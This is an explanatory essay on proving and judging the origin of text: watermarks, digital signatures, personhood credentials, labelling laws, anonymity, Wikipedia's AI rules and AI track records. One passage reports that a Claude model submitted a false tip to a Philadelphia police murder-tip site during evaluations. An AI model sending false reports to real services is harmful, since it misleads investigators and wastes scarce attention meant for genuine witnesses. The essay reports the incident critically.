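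The most useful label for the woman with the grapefruit warning would probably be the name of a pharmacist who had checked the page. Suppose the pharmacist approves 95% of true warnings and 10% of false ones. The label's likelihood ratio is then 9.5, which would raise her confidence in the warning from 75% to about 97%, whether a person or a model wrote it. If the site adds the pharmacist's name to every page automatically, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 75%. The label's value therefore depends on how reliably the pharmacist checks, which depends partly on what the pharmacist could lose by approving a false warning.

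None of these experiments tested a label that names a reviewer. The news disclosures came closest, but they described human oversight along with several other things, so the effect of naming a reviewer remains unknown. Researchers could measure it by repeating the Chinese experiment with a reviewer's name in place of the red notice. They would need to include some false posts that the reviewer had wrongly approved, to see how many readers stopped checking once they saw the name.

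## Can the origin of a text be proved?

A pharmacist's name under a drug warning helps readers only if the pharmacist put it there, and anyone can add or delete a name or label. Engineers have therefore looked for evidence of origin that is harder to fake, though such evidence can't show whether the warning is correct. A watermark can link a text to the model that produced it, a digital signature can link it to whoever published it, and a personhood credential can link the account that posted it to a human being.

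### Watermarks

Ordinary detectors look for habits that models happen to have. A watermark is a pattern that developers deliberately add to a model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple scheme:

1. Before the model chooses each word, software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
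2. The software raises the scores of the green words, so the model picks them more often.
3. To test a text later, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words.

(Models actually choose tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the test works the same way.)

A writer who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. If a text has *T* words and *g* of them are green, the test score is

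*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance surplus or shortfall. Suppose 130 of 200 words are green, where chance would give 100. The score is then (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. With a threshold of 4, the formula predicts about three false alarms in every 100,000 unmarked texts. A teacher who checked 2,000 unmarked essays a year would expect one false alarm about every 17 years.

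The test needs a fairly long text. If 65% of the words are green, 100 words give a score of only 3.0, while 800 words give 8.5.

A watermark also needs a text in which the model had real choices. At one setting Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, the software multiplies the weight of each green word by about 7.4. If two words are equally suitable and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time instead of 50%. But if "Obama" has a 99.9% chance of following "Barack" and happens to be red, its chance stays above 99%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected the watermark in 98.4% of about 500 passages of 200 tokens each. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, including some in which the model had recited existing text almost word for word. A one-line grapefruit warning could hardly carry a watermark, although the article around it could.

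The predicted false alarm rate may be too low. If a person repeats a phrase that contains a green word, a simple count includes that word every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting only the first occurrence. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also cautions that this kind of test produces more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts.

### SynthID-Text

In 2024, Google DeepMind published a more refined scheme, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*. It chooses each word through a small tournament. In a one-round version, the key randomly gives every candidate word a score of 0 or 1. The software draws two candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and picks the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

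Let *C* be the probability that both draws produce the same word. When they do, the winner's score is 1 half the time. When they produce different words, at least one of them has a score of 1 three times in four. The chance that the chosen word has a score of 1 is therefore

*C*/2 + 3(1 − *C*)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4

Unmarked text would score 1 half the time. Marked text would score 1 72.5% of the time if the model has ten equally likely words to choose from, 62.5% if it has two, and still 50% if only one word is possible. The full system runs several rounds and usually bases the scores on the four preceding tokens.

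According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has one mode that preserves text quality and another that gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark. A comparison using about 20 million answers from Google's Gemini suggested that the quality-preserving mode did not make answers worse.

Watermarked text became much more common in 2026. IT-Online reports that Anthropic's watermark for Claude is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU since August 2, 2026, and *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the marks apply to users everywhere. OpenAI's plan is narrower. According to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI plans to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, while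 businesses that build on its models can choose whether to add the mark.

Rewriting a text weakens watermarks of this kind.

### What a watermark shows

A positive result is good evidence that a particular company's model produced some of the wording, but much weaker evidence about who wrote the text. Claude's mark can appear when someone has used the model only to proofread, format or translate their own work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A pharmacist who wrote a warning in Spanish and had Claude translate it could therefore end up with a marked page. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) notes that quoting Claude can also carry the mark into a person's own document.

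A negative watermark test shows even less about a text's origin. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that unmarked text includes human writing, output from other companies' models, and output that the same company generated without the mark. A text may also be too short for the test to detect a mark.

Neither result directly shows whether the text is true, because the software marks a model's right and wrong answers alike. A mark could still help a reader who knew how accurate that company's model was on drug interactions, because it would indicate that the text came from that model.

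Delbianco and colleagues propose letting watermark detectors return an inconclusive result. The detector would compare a text's score with scores from two reference collections, one of watermarked texts and one of unmarked texts. A score common among watermarked texts but rare among unmarked ones would get the verdict "watermark supported", and the reverse would get "not supported". A score common in both collections, or rare in both, would be "inconclusive". Whoever runs the detector could set separate limits on how often it wrongly attributes a text and how often it wrongly clears one. These limits hold only if the new text resembles those in the reference collections, so a detector calibrated on essays might exceed them on medical leaflets.

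A company could instead log what its models produce and check texts against the log. This would work even for short or predictable text, but the company would have to store its users' output, some of which is surely private.

### Digital signatures

A hospital that wants readers to know a page is really its own can sign the page digitally:

1. Software reduces the page to a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one letter of the page produces a completely different hash.
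2. The hospital uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The reader's software uses the hospital's public key to check that the signature matches the page she received.

If a hospital digitally signs a text and someone then deletes "not" from "do not take with grapefruit juice", the signature check fails. A third party's certificate links the public key used in the check to the hospital's name, so the reader also depends on that third party to have verified that the key is the hospital's.

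The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Each record combines a signature with information about the file, such as who made it, which tools they used and what they changed. Stanciuc reports that Adobe, the BBC and several camera manufacturers have adopted the standard, and that Anthropic uses it for image files that Claude generates.

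C2PA suits pictures better than text. Its signed record of a file's origin is stored in the file beside the words. A PDF can carry this record, but a reader who copies a paragraph from the PDF into a message copies the text without the record. She can still compare the paragraph with the signed original if she knows where to find it.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these words, but not who wrote them, because the software will sign any file. A cardiologist can sign a chatbot's draft without reading it. The small Florida newspaper that ran a column credited to the non-existent Ervin B. Hoskins could have signed it, and the signature would have been valid. A C2PA record can state that a model helped with a text, but if the publisher entered that information by hand, readers have to trust the publisher that it is true.

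A failed check shows that the page and signature don't match, perhaps because someone tampered with the page or corrected a typo. A missing signature usually means very little, since most publishers don't sign their text and copying the text removes the signature.

A signature helps a reader judge whether a text is true only if the reader knows something about the signer. In the earlier example, a valid signature from the pharmacist would raise the woman's confidence in the grapefruit warning from 43% to 69%, if the pharmacist is as careful about what she signs as about what she writes.

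### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Signatures can identify publishers, but many people who post online have good reasons not to give their names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for them to prove that they are human without revealing anything else. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person, for example by meeting them or examining a document. It then gives them one digital credential, which they keep on their own device.

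When the holder joins a website, their device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows the website that the new user has a valid credential, but not which one. The website also receives a pseudonym that stays the same for that person on that site and is different on every other site. If a forum bans someone, they can't use the same credential to open another account there. The issuer cannot see where people use their credentials, and websites cannot link one person's pseudonyms, even if they all cooperate.

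The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break the best cryptography, which Adler and colleagues believed was the case in 2024. It makes fake accounts harder to run in large numbers, because 1,000 verified accounts on one forum would take 1,000 credentials.

A credential doesn't show that its holder wrote a particular post, because they can paste in a chatbot's answer or lend their account to someone who does. It also doesn't show that the post is true, since people lie. An account without a credential may well belong to a person who has no way of getting one or distrusts the issuer.

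Credentials would instead help readers tell how many people they are hearing from. If three verified accounts on one forum report the same side effect, the reader can be fairly sure that they belong to three people rather than one person with a bot, though all three may have got the claim from the same chatbot. This protection wouldn't extend across websites, because the privacy rules that stop anyone from tracking a user would also let one propagandist appear as a different verified person at each of seven newspapers.

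The privacy risks begin with the application, because the issuer has to learn enough about people to confirm that they are real and have not applied before. Even if the cryptography then hides everything they do, a dissident might not believe it and might stop posting. Adler and colleagues also warn about the power of issuers and websites. If most sites demanded a credential, whoever could refuse one would have great influence over who may speak online. They suggest several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. They think doing nothing also puts privacy at risk, since websites overrun by bots may resort to checking everyone's legal identity.

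A related question is whom an AI agent works for when it posts or trades on someone's behalf. One possible answer is a verifiable credential, which is an issuer's signed statement about a holder in a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium. A bank could issue one to its customer-service agent, and customers' software could check it before the customers entered an account number. Adler and colleagues call for something similar to HTTPS, the system that lets browsers check a website's identity. Marchal and colleagues want provenance systems for AI agents that supply knowledge.

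The bank's credential would show who operates the agent but not whether its answers are right. A credential could also record that a hospital had tested an agent on drug interactions, which would be evidence of how accurate its answers on that subject are, if the test was good and the agent had not changed since. Until most honest operators use such credentials, readers can infer little from an agent's lack of one.

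### What the law requires

Laws now require some of these techniques. The table shows the main rules that apply to text.

| Law | What it requires for text | Main exceptions | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems must mark output so that software can detect it | Standard editing that doesn't substantially change what the user supplied; systems that the law authorises for fighting crime | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
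| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose it | Text that a person has reviewed, if someone holds editorial responsibility | August 2, 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Providers must add a visible notice where AI text could mislead people, and a hidden label to files | Users who accept responsibility for labelling can ask for text without the visible notice | September 1, 2025 |
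| California's AI Transparency Act | Nothing, as it covers only images, video and audio | | August 2, 2026 |

Two of these dates come from postponements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of existing systems four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output. It did not postpone the duty to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Cobalt, text already in circulation before August 2, 2026 does not need a mark under the EU rules. In 2025, California's legislature moved the start of its law from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

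Article 50(2) requires marking that is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a more detailed way to comply. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code by the end of July. Signatories agree to put both digitally signed metadata and a watermark in files that can carry metadata. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The code acknowledges that marks may be less reliable at such lengths than in very long texts, so a text that is long enough to need a mark may still be too short for the mark to prove its origin.

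Most readers may not be able to check these marks. Signatories must offer free detection tools, but the code lets them restrict the ones for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until the tools become more reliable. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that access to its detector will start with researchers. The restriction makes sense because a confident but mistaken result could harm an innocent writer. But the woman with the grapefruit warning would have to find an expert to run the test, and she could more easily ask her pharmacist about grapefruit.

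The marks and the visible labels also cover different texts. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of the standard editing that the law exempts, yet Claude marks text that it has only proofread. Stan (2026) notes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. This exception applies only if an editor has reviewed the article, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that a cursory check isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if a model makes significant changes after the editor has approved the text.

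Public health counts as a matter of public interest, so this rule can cover pages about drug interactions. If every publisher obeyed it, the lack of a label on a drug page in the EU would mean that a person had written or properly reviewed it. But readers can't tell such a page from an unlabelled one whose publisher ignored the rule.

China's measures put more emphasis on visible notices, which can appear at the beginning or end of a text or beside it. People who post AI-generated content must also declare it, and platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels. Like a C2PA record, a hidden label in a file's metadata is lost when someone copies the words.

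### Who gains when only the honest take part?

People who want to deceive readers will not sign their pages under their real names, and they can use a model that adds no watermark. Some tools work better than others when these people don't cooperate.

Signatures work well. A hospital benefits from signing its pages even if no other hospital does, because readers who check can tell them from forgeries. It benefits most if it signs nearly everything. Suppose it signs 99% of its pages and forgers can never produce its signature. A forged page that claims to come from the hospital is then 100 times as likely to be unsigned as a genuine one. If the hospital signs only 30% of its pages, the forged page is just 1.4 times as likely to be unsigned, so a missing signature is very weak evidence of forgery. These figures apply to pages on a website, not to text copied into a message.

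Watermarks can put honest users at a disadvantage, because many readers trust a text less when they learn that AI was involved. Suppose 400 pages give advice about drugs:

| Pages | Number | Share that are right | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 200 | 80% | No |
| Written with a marked model by careful owners | 100 | 80% | Yes |
| Written with an unmarked model by careless owners | 100 | 50% | No |

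In this example, 80% of the marked pages are right but only 70% of the unmarked ones are, so a reader who took the mark as a warning would distrust the more accurate group. The numbers could easily be different, since many careless owners will use whichever chatbot is most convenient and never think about watermarks. Marks would then appear mostly on pages by people who weren't trying to hide their use of AI, and readers would still learn little about those who were.

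Researchers and AI developers, who don't have to accuse any particular writer, may gain more from watermarks than readers do. A researcher estimating how much text on the web comes from a given model can allow for missed marks and false detections across millions of pages, as long as she has a good idea of how common they are. AI developers can use watermarks to keep machine-written text out of the training data for new models, one of the uses Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind.

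Personhood credentials would help websites limit bots even if many people never got one, but people without one could be overlooked. If a patients' forum showed posts from verified accounts first, hardly anyone might read a report of a side effect from a refugee who had no documents. A supplement seller with a passport could get a credential, and their post claiming that the same drug is perfectly safe would appear above hers.

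## Who can answer for a text when its author is unknown?

The refugee on the patients' forum may be telling the truth about her side effect, but if she isn't, nobody will know whom to blame. Philosophers had asked how this should affect belief well before chatbots were common. Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, counts a writer as anonymous to an audience if three conditions hold:

- nobody in the audience is in a position to learn who produced the message
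- the writer can reasonably expect that nobody will
- both of these are true because the writer's identity is in some way hidden

The last condition rules out a woman who publishes a book with her name on the cover, even if no reader looks at the cover.

When people assert something, others expect them to be in a position to know it. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker needs knowledge or only good evidence, but Goldberg's argument requires only that everyone knows some such standard exists. Because of this shared expectation, a hearer may ask "How do you know?", and a speaker who shrugged and carried on would seem very odd.

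Speakers sometimes fall short of the standard, so hearers need further grounds for belief. They can consider the speaker, the way she speaks, the content and the setting. They also know, at least vaguely, that people can suffer for making careless claims, as when a reporter loses a job or a neighbour loses friends. Goldberg notes that the pressure to speak carefully grows with the severity of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

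An anonymous writer escapes nearly all accountability for a claim. Readers can see this, and the writer knows they can, so both expect less of what is written. Goldberg concludes that two equally well-informed people could receive the same claim from the same speaker, and only the one who heard it face to face would be justified in believing it. The one who received it anonymously has a general reason for doubt, which she can overcome if she knows the subject well enough to see that an ignorant person could hardly have written the message.

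This argument assumes that readers know the writer is anonymous. An invented byline is worse than none in this respect, because it hides the anonymity. The people behind "Ervin B. Hoskins" met all three conditions, but readers of the Florida newspaper saw a name above the column and had no reason to lower their expectations.

### What accountability silences

Frost-Arnold argues in *Trustworthiness and Truth* that making people answer for their posts under their real names can deprive a community of a lot of knowledge. One of her examples is HarassMap, which maps reports of street harassment in Egypt. Women there often find that others dismiss their reports or blame them for what happened, and many would say nothing if they had to sign. Another example is the Mexican citizens who posted news of drug violence on Twitter and could have been killed if they had signed their posts.

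Suppose a forum about harassment tries both policies, with these invented results:

| Policy | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous posting | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Real names only | 30 | 3 | 91% |

Readers of the second forum can put more trust in each report, but they never learn of 50 real incidents. Frost-Arnold distinguishes people who care most about avoiding false beliefs from people who care most about gaining true ones. She argues that even the first group has reason to accept anonymity, because anonymous people also correct mistakes, and a community that frightens them away will keep some errors that only they would have noticed. Anonymity can also get a fair hearing for people whom readers would otherwise discount out of prejudice. She grants that it may bring no net benefit where it mainly shields harassers, so she wants forums to enforce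 rules of civility.

A softer policy is to let everyone post anonymously and investigate only suspicious cases. In 2011, the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* gained many Western readers with its account of a lesbian's life during the Syrian uprising. After a post reported her kidnapping, a gay Syrian who wrote as Daniel Nassar began asking around and found nobody who had met her. Journalists and bloggers investigated for six days before Tom MacMaster, an American man living in Edinburgh, admitted that he had written the whole blog.

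The investigators were right, and they corrected many false beliefs. But some of them had doubted the blog because they thought no woman could be openly lesbian in Damascus. Frost-Arnold points out that this kind of suspicion falls hardest on minorities, whose true stories are most likely to surprise outsiders. Nassar reported going "back to the closet" on social media after the hoax drew attention to bloggers like him. Frost-Arnold suggests having a diverse group debate whether a case merits investigation, and appealing to people's consciences before they post, since people in experiments cheated less after reading a code of ethics. Such an appeal might deter someone who posts a hoax out of boredom, but probably not the operators who invented Hoskins.

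A speaker can withhold their legal name without being completely anonymous. Matheson (2004), in *Anonymity and Testimonial Warrant*, argues that reductionists, who require independent grounds for trusting a speaker, must ask speakers to reveal something about themselves, such as where they are, how they have behaved, which groups they belong to, or a token of membership like a doctor's white coat. A name matters only if it leads to one of these. Anti-reductionists normally require no such disclosure, but Matheson thinks they must when a reader knows that another speaker has said the opposite, and few interesting claims on the web go uncontradicted.

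On this view, the refugee could help her readers without giving her name, for instance by posting from an account that has described her treatment for three years. Someone with a language model can now produce three years' worth of plausible posts in an afternoon, but can't backdate them on someone else's server.

### How Wikipedia manages without known authors

Wikipedia is the largest test of these ideas, because most readers have no idea who wrote its articles. Frost-Arnold cites a study in which 4% of edits were vandalism and anonymous users had made 97% of the vandalising edits. In another study, unregistered users had contributed about 31% of page versions. If we combine the two, which is rough because they measured different things, the share of anonymous edits that were vandalism comes to

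(0.04 × 0.97) / 0.31 ≈ 12.5%

Nearly all the vandalism was anonymous, but only about one in eight anonymous edits was vandalism. By the same calculation, less than 0.2% of registered users' edits were vandalism. Many registered users go by pseudonyms, but other editors can inspect their accounts' history, which is the kind of identification Matheson has in mind.

In 2006 a *New York Times* article asked whether readers can judge an article credible without knowing its author. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, calls this question a red herring. People believe a story in the *Times* because it is in the *Times*, and they seldom know anything about the reporter. Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, makes a similar point but disagrees with Magnus about how reassuring it is. Fallis argues that using Wikipedia is likely to have quite good consequences, since its reliability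 compares well with that of traditional encyclopedias.

Magnus thinks an overall comparison of Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* hides too much. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts review science articles from both, and they found an average of 3.9 errors per article in Wikipedia and 3.0 in *Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles also varied more. More of them had no errors, but two were worse than *Britannica*'s worst. When Magnus asked philosophers to compare entries without knowing their source, one called Wikipedia's article on phenomenology exemplary and another called its article on bioethics bizarre.

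Tollefsen (2009), in *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*, asks how readers could assess Wikipedia if the source of testimony is the encyclopedia itself rather than its individual contributors. Readers could then hold the group behind it responsible. But different people apparently maintain the articles on phenomenology and bioethics, so it is doubtful that there is a single group whose reliability readers could learn.

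Goldberg suggests that Wikipedia might do without accountability because anyone can easily correct a mistake. How well this works depends on how quickly people correct them. Magnus planted 28 small falsehoods in biographies of philosophers, and editors removed or flagged 10 of them within 48 hours. A prankster's 13 false claims were all gone within three hours because an editor who caught one checked the account's other changes. In a third case, false text remained for three months, through nearly 200 edits.

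Correction also changes what kind of errors remain. Suppose editors keep every true claim and delete the 95% of false claims that look implausible, so that every false claim left looks plausible. If 10% of submitted claims are false, only about 0.6% of the surviving claims will be false. If 90% are false, about 31% of the survivors will be. The same editing therefore leaves very different error rates depending on what people submit.

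Wikipedia's main safeguard is its sourcing rules. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* reports that contributors must write objectively, rely on verifiable third-party sources and include no original research. A reader who doubts a sentence about grapefruit can then go to the cited journal, where the authors and editors are named. But Magnus observed in 2009 that nothing stops a contributor from inventing a source or misreading a real one, and that readers rarely follow up a reference that isn't online.

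Language models made both faults much easier to commit. Under a November 2025 guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), Wikipedia editors were not to use models to write new articles from scratch. German Wikipedia voters adopted a broader ban in February 2026 by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Editors of the English version followed on March 20, by 40 votes to 2. The new English rule covers existing articles as well as new ones, according to Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

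Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the English policy's two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. The stated reason for the ban is that machine-generated text often breaks Wikipedia's content rules. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that editors were overwhelmed by such cases.

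That can happen when a model speeds up writing but not checking. If a contributor takes two hours to write a section and a volunteer takes half an hour to check it, one volunteer can keep up with four contributors. If a model cuts the writing to five minutes, it takes six volunteers to keep up with one contributor. Goldberg's suggestion depends on correction taking little effort, which now means little effort compared with having a model write the text.

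The ban restricts how contributors write but leaves them as anonymous as before. It is hard to enforce because, as Wikipedia's own guidance warns, some people naturally write like a model. Detectors can't settle these cases, since they often flag human text that a model has only polished, and the policy allows some polishing. Editors can still delete a passage that its sources don't support, whether a person or a model wrote it, and checking the sources is probably the more useful test.

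### A false tip about a murder

In some channels, readers can't ask for sources. Police invite tips about unsolved crimes from people who may be afraid to give their names, and a witness often has nothing to offer except what she saw. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident along with other unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

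Nobody at Anthropic meant to mislead the police, so neither a penalty for lying nor a reminder about honesty would have prevented the tip. The company could still answer for it, but outsiders could identify the company as the source only because it checked its records and came forward. Someone running a similar agent at home might never notice that it had sent such a tip.

One false tip marked as spam does little harm, but a large number would. Suppose a tip line receives 200 tips a month, 10 of them useful, and detectives can follow up 50. If they can't tell which are promising, they will follow up 2.5 useful tips a month on average. If agents add 2,000 worthless tips a month, that falls to about 0.2. Stricter filtering would help, but a filter that looks for machine-written prose would also discard a tip from a frightened witness who had asked a chatbot to translate it. This would again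 do the most harm to the people Frost-Arnold wants to protect.

What Goldberg calls a security wall suits such cases better. A trusted person or group knows who the speakers are, keeps their names secret, and passes on only the claims that seem worth believing. If a claim turns out to be baseless, the public can blame the people who passed it on. Newspapers do this when a reporter meets a source and prints the information without the name. A security wall takes far more work than a web form, and a witness who trusts nobody will stay silent, so police would have reason to keep the form as well.

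### Editors who vouch

An editor can answer for a text in the same way when the unknown author is a machine. The editor doesn't need to know which sentences a model wrote, as long as someone checks the claims. The EU relies on this idea when it exempts properly reviewed articles from AI labels.

How thoroughly a publisher checks depends partly on what a mistake would cost it. If *e* is the chance that an unchecked page contains a serious error, *d* the chance that someone discovers the error and traces it to the publisher, and *L* the resulting loss, then a publisher who cares only about money will pay for a check when

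*e* × *d* × *L* > cost of checking

Suppose a pharmacist charges $40 to review a page, 10% of unreviewed pages contain a serious error, and each discovered error costs the publisher $5,000. If people discover one error in five, skipping the review costs an expected $100 a page, so the publisher will hire the pharmacist. If they discover one in twenty, the expected cost is $25 and the publisher won't. A publisher whom nobody can identify loses almost nothing when an error is discovered, so it never has a financial reason to check.

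Many editors are more conscientious than this. The formula also gives equal weight to the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, but Frost-Arnold cites research in which the chance of detection deterred people more than the size of the penalty did. Readers who report mistakes therefore do some good beyond the page they complain about, and a public log of a publisher's corrections would too. Without such a log, a reader sees the editor's name but can't easily tell how often the editor has been wrong.

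### Who signs a scientific paper?

Scientific journals usually expect a person to answer for every paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, advises against listing chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Having a human author gives readers somebody to question, but that person may not be able to answer. Hardwig illustrated this problem long before chatbots with a physics paper that had 99 authors. A researcher can now sign an analysis that a model carried out from start to finish, and she will be responsible for it under the rule even if she doesn't understand it.

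Mathematicians are arguing about another use of the author's name, giving credit. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

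Credit and responsibility for a text can belong to different parties. If Claude produced a proof, naming Claude as its source is more accurate than naming an employee who merely typed the request. But if the paper contains a mistake, Claude faces no consequences, and readers have to take their complaint to Anthropic. This is another case of the testimony gap, which a company's signature closes more directly than a model's. A paper could name both, with one line for who found the argument and another for who will correct it.

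Having a person answer for a text is less urgent for proofs that a computer can check, though somebody still has to explain to colleagues why the argument works. No comparable check exists for a medical paper, so journals seem right to insist that a person take responsibility for it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing whether authors can show that they understand their own papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers. Each submission is public, carries its authors' names, and needs a video in which an author explains the work.

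Models have made papers easier to write, and these rules give authors some reason to be selective again. A model can produce a fortieth paper as easily as a first, but authors can submit only a limited number, and colleagues will see which ones they chose. A video also takes longer to fake well than an abstract does. Still, an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with a question. The limit has not made the conference small. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665.

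A live conversation would be a harder test of whether someone can answer for a text. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A committee can do this if it has an hour with each finalist, but it would be very difficult for a conference with 1,665 submissions and impossible for the reader of a health website.

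### Can an AI system earn a track record?

When no person understands or answers for a text, readers might still learn how often the system that wrote it is right. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed public standards for this purpose. Deciding whether a system lied would require knowing what it believed, which is difficult and perhaps meaningless. The paper therefore proposed that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

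A chatbot would break this standard if it denied a grapefruit interaction printed in the drug's leaflet, but not if it repeated a claim from the leaflet that researchers later found to be mistaken. The standard rises as systems improve, since a newer system should be able to recognise more falsehoods. Evans and colleagues wanted institutions to evaluate systems before and after release.

In Google DeepMind's broader framework of March 2026, Marchal and colleagues want AI systems that supply knowledge to have three properties, of which competence is the easiest to measure. They propose that experts agree on a minimum standard for each field before anyone deploys a system widely in it. A system would have to get facts right, distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and stay accurate as the world changes. If a manufacturer reformulated a drug, for instance, the system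 should update its advice on interactions as well as its description of the pill.

The second property is falsifiability, meaning here that outsiders can find out where a conclusion went wrong. The system would set out its evidence, how much weight it gave to conflicting sources, and what would show its conclusion to be wrong. Marchal and colleagues concede that the reasoning that models write down today is often a plausible story made up to fit the answer. They also accept that a long explanation can make users overconfident, as the experiments on AI explanations suggested. Such a record would therefore probably help a professional auditor more than a patient.

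The framework's third property is epistemic virtue, which includes avoiding false statements, admitting ignorance and revising a view in light of new evidence. The framework requires only that a system reliably behave in these ways, whatever happens inside it. This makes the virtue partly measurable, for example by how often a model guesses when it lacks the information to answer.

Together these measures could give an AI system something like the record that Goldman wanted for experts. It could be better than any person's record in one respect, because testers can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, far more than they could ask a doctor. But the record is little help in judging an unsigned page unless readers know which system wrote it. To know that, they would need something like the credentials engineers have proposed for AI agents.

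### When the record may mislead

A system's track record applies only to the version that produced it, and a new version may be better in only one respect. Magnus points out in his paper on chatbots that when a company fixes an answer the public has mocked, outsiders can't tell whether it improved the system in general or corrected only that answer.

Rebuilding a record takes many questions. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would still answer 300 randomly chosen questions correctly about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A tester therefore needs about 300 correct answers and no mistakes to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and must repeat the test for each topic and each version of the system. The AA-Omniscience test averages only about 143 questions per topic, so even a perfect score on one topic couldn't rule out a 2% error rate with 95% confidence.

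The old record keeps some value after an update, because a new version usually has much in common with the last. Marchal and colleagues suggest that developers publicly log significant updates and retract outputs that prove false. With a log, readers would at least know when to start doubting the old figures. Developers could also keep a tested version available unchanged, which a hospital might prefer to a slightly better one that nobody has examined.

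Developers also have their own interests. They choose which results to advertise, and they can train a model on questions that resemble a well-known test. Marchal and colleagues add that a company that earns money by keeping users may hesitate to sell a model that contradicts them, even when they need to be contradicted. All eight people who wrote the framework work for Google, which sells such models. This is a reason to have somebody else write the tests, but not to reject their proposals, several of which would constrain Google. They themselves call for independent benchmarking and standards that outsiders can audit.

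It is hard for testers to stay independent. A tester may depend on a developer for money or early access to models, and may worry about losing it after a harsh report. Governments could put pressure on testers too. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests might capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. If an official tester marked down every system that reported a true but unwelcome statistic, developers would have a commercial reason to train their models to deny it. Marchal and colleagues would involve experts, educators and community representatives in setting the standards, which spreads the power among more people without removing it.

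It would help to have several testers with different funders, because a developer or a ministry would then have to influence all of them. The testers could keep their questions secret until after a test and then publish them, so anyone could check them for bias. They could also include questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as next month's inflation figure or the result of a drug trial that is still running. Once the results were known, readers could score the forecasts themselves without trusting the tester's judgement. This works only for claims that later events will confirm or refute, and only if nobody has falsified the published figures. It wouldn't show whether a system's account of a private meeting was true, or its account of a stranger's year of insomnia on a new drug.
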